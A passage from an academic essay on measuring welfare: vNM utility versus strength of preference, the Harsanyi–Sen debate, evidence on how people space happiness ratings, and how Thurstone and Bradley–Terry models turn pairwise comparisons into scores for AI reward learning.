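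*r*(*x*) − *m*(*x*) = *v*′(*x*) · *r*ᵥ,

where *r*ᵥ is the risk aversion of *u* when *v*, instead of *x*, is the quantity at stake. The two kinds of risk aversion can have opposite signs. If each extra orange matters less, with *v* = √*x*, but the person values gambles by the average number of oranges, then *u* = *v*². This person looks neutral about risk and is in fact drawn to it.

### Bernoulli's hypothesis

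So far *v* has been a scale of preference strength, which need not be a scale of welfare either. The philosopher John Broome used the name "Bernoulli's hypothesis" for the claim that an outcome's goodness for a person is cardinally the same as its vNM utility. If the hypothesis is true, the traveller benefits more from going from Amsterdam to Dublin than from going from Bangkok to Cardiff, whatever the traveller says about the strength of these preferences.

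The hypothesis is most plausible if the lotteries are ranked by how good they are for the person, because people can get even the order of outcomes wrong when they choose. *Back to Kahneman* (Read, 2024) describes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's evidence that people often choose options that turn out to be worse experiences for them. But even a perfect ranking of lotteries by goodness would not settle whether differences in *u* are differences in goodness.

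The best-known dispute about this concerns a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes a fixed population, and that each person's ranking of lotteries and an overall ranking from society's point of view all satisfy the vNM axioms. It also assumes that a lottery that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone. Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must then follow the sum of everyone's vNM utilities, given a suitable choice of units. He took this to prove utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare.

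Amartya Sen objected that the theorem adds up the wrong numbers, or at least that Harsanyi had not shown them to be the right ones. Suppose that Ann and Bob each have a vNM utility equal to the square root of their welfare, that their welfare is comparable, and that the overall ranking weights their utilities equally:

| Outcome | Ann's welfare | Bob's welfare | Total welfare | Total vNM utility |
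|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Equal | 36 | 36 | 72 | 12 |

A utilitarian picks the unequal outcome, but the sum in Harsanyi's theorem is higher for the equal one, because taking square roots gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. Every premise of the theorem can hold in this example, so the theorem alone does not show that we should maximise total welfare. The economist John Weymark stated the objection formally. The vNM axioms fix *u* only among scales that rank lotteries by their average value, and they do not require a measure of welfare to be one of those scales.

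Harsanyi replied that Sen's alternative was a "camouflage operation". If we accept the axioms, we judge every policy by a sum of vNM utilities, in which each person's utility represents that person's interests, so Harsanyi saw nothing to gain from refusing to call those utilities welfare. His view also better met the demand for evidence, since choices between lotteries give *u* an observable basis and Sen's welfare numbers seemed to have none. In an imaginary dialogue, Sen admitted that his numbers came from introspection, but answered that Harsanyi's did too when Harsanyi compared one person's utility with another's.

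Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "welfare" had a precise enough meaning for Sen's objection to succeed. Someone moving cubic boxes might ask whether a box "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, but not if it refers to volume. In everyday use, people can agree on which box is bigger without having settled which of these ratios they mean. Greaves suggests that "welfare" was similar before decision theory. People could say which lives were better and make some rough comparisons of differences in welfare, such as that a hundred dollars helps a poor person more than a comfortable one, but many scales fit those judgments. Harsanyi could then make the word more precise by tying it to *u*, just as physicists after Einstein had to choose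 between two quantities that "mass" might have meant.

Greaves also argues that *u* is a better candidate than its rivals. One rival counts the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states. Another uses whatever quantity in the brain turns out to produce happiness, such as the firing rate of some type of neuron. Neither has a guaranteed connection with how much a change matters, but a scale built from rankings of lotteries does, because ranking lotteries requires weighing the importance of one possible gain against another. Greaves calls the case for this conclusion sketchy and somewhat inconclusive.

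In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepted that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he held that their proposal was still inadequate as a normative argument.

The case of the traveller may be the strongest point against Greaves. If people's judgments about gaps were consistent with one another and regularly disagreed with *u*, those judgments would be evidence of what people mean by "how much better", and tying the phrase to *u* would change its meaning. Even if Greaves is right to call *u* "welfare", scores fitted to judgments of strength still estimate *v*, not *u*.

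### Do the two scales differ in practice?

Whether people resemble the traveller is an empirical question. Early studies found differences between *u* and *v*, but they assumed expected utility, and different ways of measuring *u* from gambles gave results that differed from one another by about as much. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, tried to remove this problem. They interviewed 50 economics students in France individually and dropped three who gave erratic answers.

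They first measured utility from gambles in a way that probability weighting cannot distort. A participant compared two lotteries. One gave a one-third chance of 5,000 francs, and otherwise 2,000. The other gave a one-third chance of a larger amount, and otherwise 1,000. The researchers adjusted the larger amount until the two lotteries were equally good, then put it in place of the 5,000 and repeated the procedure until they had six amounts. If *w* is the weight that the participant gives to a one-third chance, each indifference implies

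*w* · [*U*(new amount) − *U*(previous amount)] = (1 − *w*) · [*U*(2,000) − *U*(1,000)].

The right-hand side is the same every time, so the amounts rise in equal steps of utility whatever *w* is.

The other measurement involved no gambles. Participants took the first step, from 5,000 francs to their own first amount, and stated which further increase would be an equally strong improvement, and so on up to the sixth step. The average amounts, in francs, were:

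| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From gambles | 8,048 | 11,002 | 14,244 | 18,023 | 22,165 | 26,810 |
| From strength of preference | 8,048 | 11,482 | 15,076 | 19,268 | 24,210 | 30,161 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The strength amounts are higher at every step after the first. The researchers think this may be because participants gave too much weight to the two amounts they started from. Decisions depend on the spacing, which is very similar. The third amount from gambles, 14,244 francs, is by construction halfway in utility between 5,000 and 26,810. Interpolating between the average strength answers puts it 51% of the way, although in money it is only 42% of the way.

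The researchers also asked 34 of the participants what guaranteed amount would be as good as each of various lotteries. Answers about one-third chances agreed with both scales, but answers about two-thirds chances did not when the researchers assumed expected utility, so the experiment could detect a difference. The disagreement disappeared when they gave a two-thirds chance a weight of 0.51, which was typical in earlier studies.

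This is encouraging evidence that people have a single underlying scale, but it is limited. The outcomes were gains of money, and the gambles were hypothetical because participants received a flat fee. The researchers applied the same weighting curve to everyone and compared averages. Their analyses of individuals gave no significant results, so some participants could be relatively risk averse and others drawn to risk. The researchers also suggest that the first method may indirectly measure strength of preference. Each of its questions asks, in effect, whether an increase in the larger prize makes up for a fixed loss of 1,000 francs in the smaller one. The later questions, about amounts received for certain, have a different format, so the agreement is less likely to be only an artefact of the method.

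### The missing premise

Even with a perfect match in this experiment, expected strength would not predict what the participants chose. On average, they valued a gamble with a two-thirds chance of their highest amount and a one-third chance of 5,000 francs at 13,329 francs. An agent maximising expected *v* would value it at roughly 18,000 francs. If offered 15,000 francs for certain instead of the gamble, the typical participant would take the money, but the agent would take the gamble. Whether the agent's choice serves the participant depends on whether probability weighting is a mistake or, as Buchak's theory allows, a reasonable attitude to risk.

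A strength scale therefore supports choosing by expected value only with a further premise about risk. One such premise is that the person is relatively risk neutral, which we can test by offering gambles. Another is that the agent ought to treat equal gains in welfare as equally important at any probability, whatever the person would choose. This second premise is a moral claim, and it applies only if the strength scale measures welfare.

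A weaker premise would let the agent correct the scale instead of using it unchanged. David Bell and Howard Raiffa, whose argument Dyer and Sarin discuss, held that a rational person's risk aversion relative to *v* should be constant. (This differs from what economists usually call constant relative risk aversion, which is relative to wealth.) For someone relatively risk averse, this means that *u* is an affine transformation of −*e*^(−*kv*), with a single unknown number *k*. One question about a gamble would then be enough to convert the whole strength scale into a utility scale. Dyer and Sarin conjectured that the same risk attitude also applies to different kinds of outcome. If so, a car buyer who can answer questions about gambles on price but not on appearance would only need to supply strengths for both, and an analyst could apply the risk attitude from price to appearance.

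A second gamble can test the assumption that absolute risk aversion is constant. The traveller has a break-even probability of 0.71 for an outcome halfway up the strength scale. Under the assumption, that implies a break-even probability of 0.43 for an outcome a quarter of the way up. The traveller would actually answer 0.50, so an agent relying on the assumption would wrongly accept a 45% chance of Cardiff in place of that outcome.

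## Can people report intensity of feeling on an equal-interval scale?

Building a strength scale from judgments about gaps takes many questions. Most surveys instead ask people for a number, such as their happiness or pain out of ten. If equal gaps between these numbers reflect equal differences in feeling, the ratings already form a cardinal scale of intensity. Psychologists first studied this possibility with sensations such as brightness and loudness, where they could at least measure the stimulus.

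### Three ways to put numbers on a sensation

In 1860 the physicist Gustav Fechner proposed building a scale of sensation from just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes in a stimulus that a person can reliably detect. Ernst Weber had found that this smallest change is roughly a constant fraction of the stimulus, so someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 can just tell 200 from 204. Fechner assumed that every just-noticeable difference adds the same amount of sensation. If so, sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, and each doubling adds an equal step.

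Counting just-noticeable differences cannot confirm that assumption, because the count is the same however large each difference feels. In the 1950s Stevens, the psychologist who had classified the types of scale, asked people directly about the size of their sensations. In his method, magnitude estimation, an experimenter might call one light 10 and ask people to number other lights in proportion, so a light that looks twice as bright gets 20. The answers roughly followed a power law, in which sensation is proportional to the stimulus's intensity raised to a fixed exponent. For brightness the exponent is about one third, so a light must be about eight times as intense to look twice as bright.

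The two methods give different distances between the same sensations. Suppose three lights have intensities of 1, 8 and 64. On Fechner's scale, the middle light is halfway between the other two, because each step multiplies the intensity by eight. On Stevens's scale, the lights have brightnesses of 1, 2 and 4, so the middle light is a third of the way from the dimmest to the brightest.

Surveys use a third method, category rating, which offers a fixed set of answers such as 1 to 7. In 1957 Stevens and Eugene Galanter compared category ratings with magnitude estimates for a dozen kinds of stimulus. For loudness, brightness and other sensations that vary in amount, plotting one against the other gave a curve. Compared with their magnitude estimates, people's category ratings spread the weaker stimuli over more of the scale and the stronger ones over less of it. The two methods gave the same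 order but different spacing, so at most one of them can have the right spacing.

The same thing can happen with happiness. Tanaka, Yamada and colleagues (2016), in *Overstatement in happiness reporting with ordinal, bounded scale*, showed 30 people sums of money between 0 and 10,000 yen that they might win. The participants said how happy each sum made them, sometimes on a scale from 1 to 9 and sometimes with any whole number from 0 upwards. The researchers then rescaled both sets of answers to the same range. The open-ended answers rose in a straight line with the money, while the 1-to-9 answers rose quickly at first and then flattened. The two formats also gave different curves when participants judged how much of a pattern was white. The experiment does not show which format is closer to what people felt.

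### Can a different spacing reverse an average?

Economists routinely average ratings of happiness and life satisfaction. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that such answers almost never determine which of two groups is happier on average. A made-up case shows the simplest form of the problem:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if scored 1, 2, 3 | Average if scored 1, 2.5, 3 |
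|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.10 | 2.45 |
| Group B | 20% | 45% | 35% | 2.15 | 2.38 |

Group B has more people in both the top and the bottom category. Its lead over group A is

0.15 × (upper gap) − 0.10 × (lower gap),

so B is ahead only if the upper gap is more than two thirds as large as the lower one. The answers themselves contain no information about that.

If group B had more people in the top category and fewer in the bottom one, no new set of scores could reverse the order. Bond and Lang's argument still applies, because each category includes a range of feelings. The "very happy" members of one group could be far happier than those of the other. Statisticians usually deal with this by assuming that the underlying feelings follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose this method gives group A an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and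 group B an average of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If we apply an exponential function to everyone's underlying happiness, the averages become *e*^(1 + 1²/2), or about 4.5, for group A and *e*^(0.8 + 1.5²/2), or about 6.9, for group B. The order has reversed, yet both versions predict the same survey answers, because the boundaries between the categories are transformed in the same way as the feelings. The order is safe from this kind of change only if the two groups have exactly the same standard deviation.

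A companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, re-examined nine well-known findings, including how happiness varies with age, marriage and disability. None of them held without assumptions about how happiness is distributed. Comparing medians avoids part of the problem, since the middle person stays in the middle under any monotone transformation. But a lottery's expected score is a mean, so comparing medians doesn't help to value lotteries.

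### Reasons to expect even or uneven spacing

Bond and Lang show that uneven spacing could reverse a result, but not that people's spacing is uneven. Wodak (2018), in *What If Well-Being Measurements Are Non-Linear?*, gives some reasons to suspect that it is. The loudest sound we can tolerate has about 10 million times the pressure of the softest we can hear, and untrained listeners rate loudness on a scale closer to logarithmic than linear. Wodak suggests that the range from slight pain to agony may be similarly vast, and that people may compress it similarly. But felt loudness may itself grow with the logarithm of pressure, in which case those listeners are reporting their sensations accurately and the analogy gives less reason to suspect uneven spacing.

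Wodak's other argument is that we would tend to believe wellbeing scales are evenly spaced even if they were not, so the belief is unjustified unless we have evidence for it. Numerals are evenly spaced, and people easily transfer properties of numerals to whatever the numerals stand for, as when someone thinks 32 °F is twice as hot as 16 °F. Wodak illustrates the danger with a standard example in ethics, which compares an outcome where two groups are both at 50 with an outcome where one group is at 10 and the other at 90. The totals are equal at face value. But if the lives readers picture for 10, 50 and 90 have true levels of 5, 65 and 83.75, the equal outcome has a much higher total. The same arithmetic applies to one person's gamble. An even chance of 10 or 90 is as good as a certain 50 at face value, but on the true levels the gamble is worth about 44 and the certain outcome is worth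 65.

The philosopher Michael Plant argues that people have a reason to space their answers evenly. People who answer a vague question want to be understood, so they use the scale as they expect others to use it. Equal steps are the obvious convention, just as two people who have to meet without communicating might both choose a city's main station. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, object that a convention that makes communication easy may not reflect the range of people's feelings. They add that familiarity with rulers and weighing scales might lead people to impose equal steps where they don't fit the feelings being reported.

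People's later actions provide a check that does not depend on what they say about the scale. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used surveys that followed people in Germany, the UK and Australia for 20 to 34 years. It tested whether a single satisfaction rating predicted what the person did next, such as leaving a job, a home or a partner. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the rating predicted better than a whole set of economic and social variables, including income and education, though often only narrowly.

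The chance of leaving fell in nearly a straight line as satisfaction rose. This shape is more informative about cardinality than predictive success, which is not evidence of it on its own, as we saw in the first section. We would expect a straight line if people space their ratings evenly and their chance of leaving falls steadily as they feel more satisfied. But we would also see one if both relationships were curved and the curves cancelled out, and Kaiser and Oswald could not observe the feelings themselves to rule this out. The evidence is also weaker for very dissatisfied people, because most answers were in the upper part of the scale.

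### How uneven is the spacing?

*A Happy Probability* (2024) proposes replacing the question of whether ratings are ordinal or cardinal with the question of how close to cardinal they are. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, put a number on this closeness. They take the gaps between neighbouring ratings and calculate

*C* = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest standard deviation the gaps could have).

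*C* is 0 when all the gaps are equal, and 1 when the whole range lies between two neighbouring ratings. For groups A and B, the scores 1, 2.5 and 3 have a *C* of 0.5. But the two averages become equal at a *C* of only 0.2, when the lower gap is one and a half times the upper one.

In April 2026 Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 adults in the UK and the US to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They then asked them to move sliders along a line so that the distances between the numbers matched how they had used the scale. Each slider started in a random position to avoid suggesting equal gaps. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average *C* was 0.174, after a correction for people who may not have bothered to move the sliders far enough. About 36% said they had intended equal gaps, roughly another third had a *C* below 0.2, and very few exceeded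 0.5. Age, income and similar characteristics explained almost none of the variation in *C*.

An average *C* of 0.174 is larger than it looks on a scale that runs to 1, because sliders left in random positions would average only about 0.3. Over a third of participants count as exactly 0, so the others must average about 0.27. Kaiser and Lepinteur call these deviations mild, and some could come from careless placement instead of uneven use of the scale. Most of the other methods they report gave lower values. Comparing ordinary answers with those of people told to treat the steps as equal gave 0.12, as did another researcher's survey that asked directly about the size of each gap. Comparing people's ratings of their own height with their actual height gave 0.14, and the same test with weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another.

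Wodak's objection applies to the slider task, since people may move the numbers towards equal gaps simply because numerals look evenly spaced. The height test avoids this, but it assumes that people use a satisfaction scale in the same way as a height scale. A pilot survey of 128 people in the UK by the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation, gives some reason to doubt that people space their ratings the same way for different subjects. Its researchers asked participants which heights, numbers of friends and incomes they would rate 0, 5 and 10. On average, the height rated 5 was 52% of the way from the height rated 0 to the height rated 10. The equivalent figure was 34% for friends and only 12% for income. A few very large answers affect the income figure, and people may have been rating what money does for them instead of the number of pounds. When the researchers showed participants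 several possible curves for their use of the life-satisfaction scale, 56% chose the straight line.

### Signs, significance and relative magnitudes

To find out how much uneven spacing matters in practice, Kaiser and Lepinteur re-ran the regressions behind over 40,000 estimates in more than 80 economics papers. Of these estimates, 28,522 come from 73 papers on wellbeing. The rest concern ratings of trust, attitudes to risk, political preferences and similar subjects. For each estimate, they searched for the most even spacing that would overturn the result. The table gives the share of wellbeing results that can be overturned, first by spacings within the range of *C* they consider plausible (up to about 0.2) and then by any spacing that keeps the ratings in order. The rows on significance cover only the estimates discussed in the papers' text.

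| What changes | Plausible spacing | Any spacing |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate changes sign | 25% | 60% |
| A result significant at the 5% level loses significance | 15% | 24% |
| A non-significant result becomes significant | 30% | 60% |

The signs that researchers usually care about are more robust than the first row suggests. Among the estimates discussed in the text that are significant at the 5% level, almost none change sign under a plausible spacing. Whether a result stays significant depends heavily on its original *p*-value. About 85% of results with *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.05 can lose significance under a plausible spacing, whereas 95% of those with *p*-values below 0.001 stay significant under any spacing. Other survey measures have the same problem as happiness. In the five leading economics journals, 41% of the wellbeing estimates can change sign under some spacing, compared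 with 56% of those on attitudes to risk and 58% of those on trust.

Relative magnitudes are much less stable. In nine studies with data on both unemployment and household income, Kaiser and Lepinteur compared the harm from unemployment with the benefit of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income. Across plausible spacings, the average ratio of harm to benefit ranges from about 2 to about 5. The problem remains even with precise data from more than 1.2 million responses to a US survey. Equal spacing implies that it would take about $226,000 a year to make up for the effect of unemployment on someone with the median household income, but with a *C* of 0.2, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

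### Why gambles need relative magnitudes

Choosing between two certain outcomes only requires knowing which is better, but deciding whether to take a gamble also requires knowing how large the possible gain is relative to the possible loss. Suppose we treat these estimates as causal, and consider a career move that will either double someone's income or leave them unemployed on their present income. Doubling an income adds 0.69 to its logarithm. If the loss from unemployment is 2 times the gain from a one-unit rise in log income, the move is worthwhile as long as the risk of unemployment is below 0.69 / (0.69 + 2), or about 26%. If it is 5 times the gain, the limit is about 12%. Income is good and unemployment bad under either ratio, but a move with a 20% risk of unemployment is worthwhile only if the ratio is 2.

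Even a small *C* leaves room for large errors in a break-even probability. On a 0-to-10 scale with a *C* of 0.2, each of the five lower gaps might cover 16% of the range and each of the five upper gaps 4%. An outcome rated 5 would then be 80% of the way up the range, so its break-even probability against outcomes rated 0 and 10 would be 0.8 instead of 0.5. If the large gaps were all at the top, it would be 0.2. Those are the extremes for these ten gaps, and if they came in random order, the error would typically be about 0.1. To correct a break-even probability, we need to know where the large gaps are as well as how much the gaps vary.

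Evenly spaced ratings would still measure only strength of feeling, which need not match utility under risk. In a survey of 300 people in the UK, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) found that most respondents were risk averse about life satisfaction itself (*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*).

### The ends of the scale

The most serious gambles involve extreme outcomes, where ratings may be least reliable. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that the most intense pleasures and pains are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. In a 2019 online pilot, they asked people to recall their two most painful and two most pleasurable experiences. Participants rated each experience from 0 to 10, with decimals allowed, and then estimated how many times more intense the first of each pair was than the second.

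After removing likely bots, the researchers had 97 participants. The median answer was that the most intense experience was twice as intense as the next, for both pain and pleasure. Participants' ratings implied much smaller ratios. For pain, the median ratings were 9.6 and 8.0, a ratio of 1.2. More than 85% of participants stated a larger ratio than their own ratings implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people may space their ratings fairly evenly up to about 8 and squeeze everything more intense into the rest of the scale.

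Suppose a pain rated 10 is really twice as bad as a pain rated 8. A patient can accept a pain rated 8 for certain or take a treatment that will cause either no pain or a pain rated 10. If we take the ratings at face value, the treatment has the lower expected pain when the chance of the worse pain is below 80%. Since the worse pain is really twice as bad, that chance would have to be below 50%.

The evidence for this is thin. People may say "twice as bad" without meaning a precise ratio, and they were comparing memories. Reaching a range of 100 from a ratio of two also requires assuming five or six more steps of similar size. In Kaiser and Lepinteur's slider task, the positions of large and small gaps varied between people with no clear pattern, which counts against the idea that people generally compress the top of the scale. But their participants were rating satisfaction with life as a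 whole, which may have a narrower range than momentary pain, so an agent choosing between risks of severe pain cannot safely assume the same spacing.

Death is another extreme outcome, and a satisfaction scale does not include it. In its pilot, the Happier Lives Institute asked participants where they would put themselves on the scale if they were exactly as satisfied as dissatisfied with their lives. The average answer was 5.3. The Institute also asked 79 of them at what level their lives would stop being worth living, leaving aside any effects on other people. The average was about 1.3, and nearly half chose 0. The sample was small, and some people may have been reluctant to call any life not worth living. Others may value things in life besides satisfaction, in which case the scale doesn't fully measure their welfare.

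Evaluating a gamble with a risk of death requires a score for death. Consider someone who rates their life at 6 and could have an operation that will either raise it to 8 or kill them. If death is as good for them as living at 1.3, the operation is worthwhile when its chance of success is above (6 − 1.3) / (8 − 1.3), or about 70%. An agent that put death at 5.3, the point between satisfaction and dissatisfaction, would recommend the operation at any chance above about 26%.

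## How do comparisons become numbers, and what fixes the distances?

Asking people which of two outcomes is better avoids the problem of how they space their ratings, because nobody has to give a number. A statistical model assigns the numbers afterwards. If everyone gave the same answer every time, the answers would rank the outcomes but not show how far apart they are. But people disagree with one another, and the same person gives different answers on different days, usually more often when two outcomes are close in value. The models behind most learned welfare scores infer distances from this inconsistency, placing two outcomes further apart the more one-sided the answers are.

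### Noise as the unit

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the first such model in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He supposed that each thing a person judges makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve around a typical value. The person picks whichever thing makes the better impression at that moment. If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the typical values of two things, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of their impressions, and ρ is the correlation between the impressions, then

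*S*₁ − *S*₂ = *x*₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Here *x*₁₂ is the proportion of judgments that favour the first thing, converted into standard deviations of a bell curve. A proportion of 50% gives 0, and 84% gives about 1.

Choice rates alone cannot determine all these unknowns, so most users of the equation simplify it. The simplest version, which Thurstone calls Case V in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, assumes that all the spreads are equal. If the impressions also vary independently, the square root is the same for every pair and can serve as the unit of the scale. The chance of choosing the first thing is then Φ(*S*₁ − *S*₂), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This scale measures value in units of noise, and in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* Thurstone called the spread of a single stimulus "the natural unit for psychological measurement". He also applied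 the method beyond sensations, and *The Measurement of Value* includes his work on how serious people consider different offences to be.

AI developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each item *i* has a positive strength γᵢ, and the chance that people choose *i* over *j* is γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). An item with a strength of 3 therefore beats an item with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. Writing *u*ᵢ for the logarithm of γᵢ turns this into

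P(*i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ))),

which is the logistic curve. Solving for the gap gives *u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ = ln[P / (1 − P)], the logarithm of the odds. The model also follows from Thurstone's story if the impressions vary according to a slightly lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution, instead of a bell curve.

Adding a constant to every Bradley–Terry score changes no prediction, so the zero is arbitrary. Doubling every score does change the predictions, but only because the model holds the amount of noise fixed. If the same raters became more consistent, all the gaps could double even though the outcomes were no better or worse. This wouldn't distort choices under risk, because the break-even probabilities would stay the same. The break-even probabilities are wrong when the model uses the wrong curve to convert score gaps into choice probabilities, or when some comparisons are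 noisier than others.

### The choice of curve

Suppose 73.1% of people prefer a middle outcome to the worst one, and 99.3% prefer the best outcome to the middle one. These rates imply gaps of 1 and 5 on the logistic curve, and 0.62 and 2.47 on the normal curve. The difference in units doesn't matter, but the ratio between the gaps falls from 5 to 4. The ratio can vary even more with two less common link functions. One is a straight line, on which the choice rate is 50% plus half the gap, up to a maximum of 100%. The other is the Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% very slowly.

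| Link function | Worst to middle | Middle to best | Ratio of gaps | Break-even probability of the middle outcome | People in 10,000 expected to prefer the worst outcome to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.46 | 0.99 | 2.1 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Normal | 0.62 | 2.47 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Logistic | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.0 | 0.17 | 25 |
| Cauchy | 0.89 | 47.6 | 54 | 0.02 | 66 |

All four curves fit the two observed rates perfectly, but they can lead to different decisions. Suppose an agent can trade the middle outcome for a gamble with an 18% chance of the best outcome and an 82% chance of the worst. It would accept on the logistic scores and refuse on the normal ones. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives better fit to data and mathematical convenience as the usual reasons for preferring the logistic curve. For choice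 rates between 60% and 90%, a logistic gap is always 1.6 to 1.7 times the normal one, so the two curves give the outcomes almost the same relative spacing. The spacings diverge when nearly everyone agrees.

The last column of the table shows that data can, in principle, distinguish the curves. Once two gaps are known, each curve predicts the rate for the third pair. Ten outcomes have 45 choice rates but only nine independent gaps, which leaves 36 predictions to check. In practice, the check may require a lot of data. Distinguishing 10 dissenters in 10,000 from 25 in 10,000 takes several thousand judgments of a single pair.

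### Debreu's theorem

In 1958 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that, with enough data of the right kind, nobody needs to assume a curve at all. His theorem, which Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, restates, gives conditions under which there is a scale *u* such that

P(*a* over *b*) ≥ P(*c* over *d*) exactly when *u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*) ≥ *u*(*c*) − *u*(*d*).

One condition, the quadruple condition, applies to any four options. Suppose a traveller who sometimes wavers picks Cardiff over Bangkok at least as reliably as Dublin over Amsterdam. The traveller must then pick Cardiff over Dublin at least as reliably as Bangkok over Amsterdam, and the reverse must hold too. Any scale of the required kind implies this, because *u*(Cardiff) − *u*(Bangkok) ≥ *u*(Dublin) − *u*(Amsterdam) rearranges to *u*(Cardiff) − *u*(Dublin) ≥ *u*(Bangkok) − *u*(Amsterdam).

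The other condition, solvability, requires a rich supply of options. If the traveller picks Cardiff over one city 90% of the time and over another 60% of the time, then for every rate in between there must be an option that Cardiff beats at exactly that rate. This supply provides midpoints, which fix the scale as they did for judgments about gaps. An option lies halfway between Cardiff and Amsterdam if it loses to Cardiff exactly as often as it beats Amsterdam. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, derived a similar theorem from the axioms of Suppes and Winet. They note that the resulting scale is unique up to a linear transformation, so it is cardinal. One can then find the link function by plotting the choice rates against the gaps.

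The theorem gives much less when there are only a few options. For three options, Davidson and Marschak show that a scale exists if the choice rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, each at least half the time, then *a* beats *c* at a rate no lower than either of those. But the order of the rates shows only which of the two gaps is larger, which is too little to fix a break-even probability.

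The quadruple condition can also fail for ordinary reasons. In an example of Ryan's, the choice rate rises with the gap between the options but never exceeds 75%, as it might if a rater answered at random half the time. If one very good option is slightly better than another, the rater prefers it slightly more than half the time. The quadruple condition then requires the better option to beat a poor one more often than the second-best does. But both beat the poor option 75% of the time, so no scale of Debreu's kind exists.

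A scale that meets all the conditions still may not suit decisions under risk. Davidson and Marschak, who included gambles among their options, stated a further requirement that the score of a coin toss between *a* and *b* lie halfway between the scores of *a* and *b*. People must then choose *a* over the coin toss exactly as often as they choose the coin toss over *b*. The relatively risk-averse traveller in the earlier example would fail this test if the choice rates followed strength of preference. For that traveller, a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam is only as good as an outcome a quarter of the way up the strength scale, so the traveller would choose Cardiff over the toss much more reliably than the toss over Amsterdam.

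### When noise makes a good ruler

Economists who study how people choose routes to work, jobs or products have a good defence of these scales. In their random utility models, a choice depends on each option's utility plus influences that the researcher doesn't observe, such as the weather or the person's mood. These influences are measured in the same units as everything else the person cares about. If people seldom reverse a choice, only a strong unobserved influence could outweigh the difference in utility between the options, so that difference must be large. If an extra £1 on the fare shifts the log odds as much as an extra ten minutes on the train, the two are equally bad for the passenger. Economists use such comparisons to estimate what people would pay for a faster journey.

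The defence works if the unobserved influences have the same spread in every comparison. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example where the spread differs. Specimens A, B and C increase in excellence, and the spread of people's impressions grows by half at each step. People judge B better than A 71% of the time, and C better than B equally often. If the spread were constant, these equal rates would imply equal gaps and a break-even probability of 0.5 for B. The gap from B to C is actually 1.5 times the gap from A to B, so the correct value is 0.4. Comparing C with A would barely reveal the error, because the equal-noise model predicts that 86.6% of judgments will favour C and the true figure is 84.5%.

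Comparisons that everyone answers the same way pose a more serious problem. Davidson and Marschak point out that a person will always take six cents over five, and a large sum over nothing. If equal choice rates meant equal gaps in value, an extra cent would be worth as much as the large sum. They call this "intuitively absurd" and restrict their theory to sets of options in which no choice is certain. Ryan reports the same weakness in later experiments, where people rarely pick an option that is obviously worse in every respect, however small its disadvantage. How consistently people choose depends on how easy the options are to compare, as well as on how much they differ in value.

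For welfare scores, the worst outcomes are the most likely to fall into this range. Suppose that 99% of people prefer no injury to a paper cut, and 99.9% prefer a paper cut to losing a leg. The Bradley–Terry gaps are ln 99, or about 4.6, and ln 999, or about 6.9. The break-even probability of the paper cut is then 6.9 / 11.5, or 0.6, so an agent maximising the expected score would accept almost a 40% risk of losing a leg to avoid a certain paper cut. Collecting more answers would not solve this. If losing a leg is at least 10,000 times as bad as a paper cut, the scores could reflect that only if people were almost evenly split between the paper cut and no injury. If the gap between no injury and losing a leg were 10, the gap between no injury and a paper cut could be at most 0.001, and at most about 50.03% of people would choose to avoid the paper cut.

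One remedy, which Sun and colleagues recommend, is to compare outcomes that are close together, because small errors in a choice rate near 100% produce enormous errors in the gap. Researchers could then measure the distance from a paper cut to a lost leg by adding up the small gaps across a long chain of intermediate injuries, each slightly worse than the last. The sum is reliable only to the extent that the noise stays the same throughout the chain.

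Noise can also hide a large difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models each comparison's log odds as

η + β × (true difference in value),

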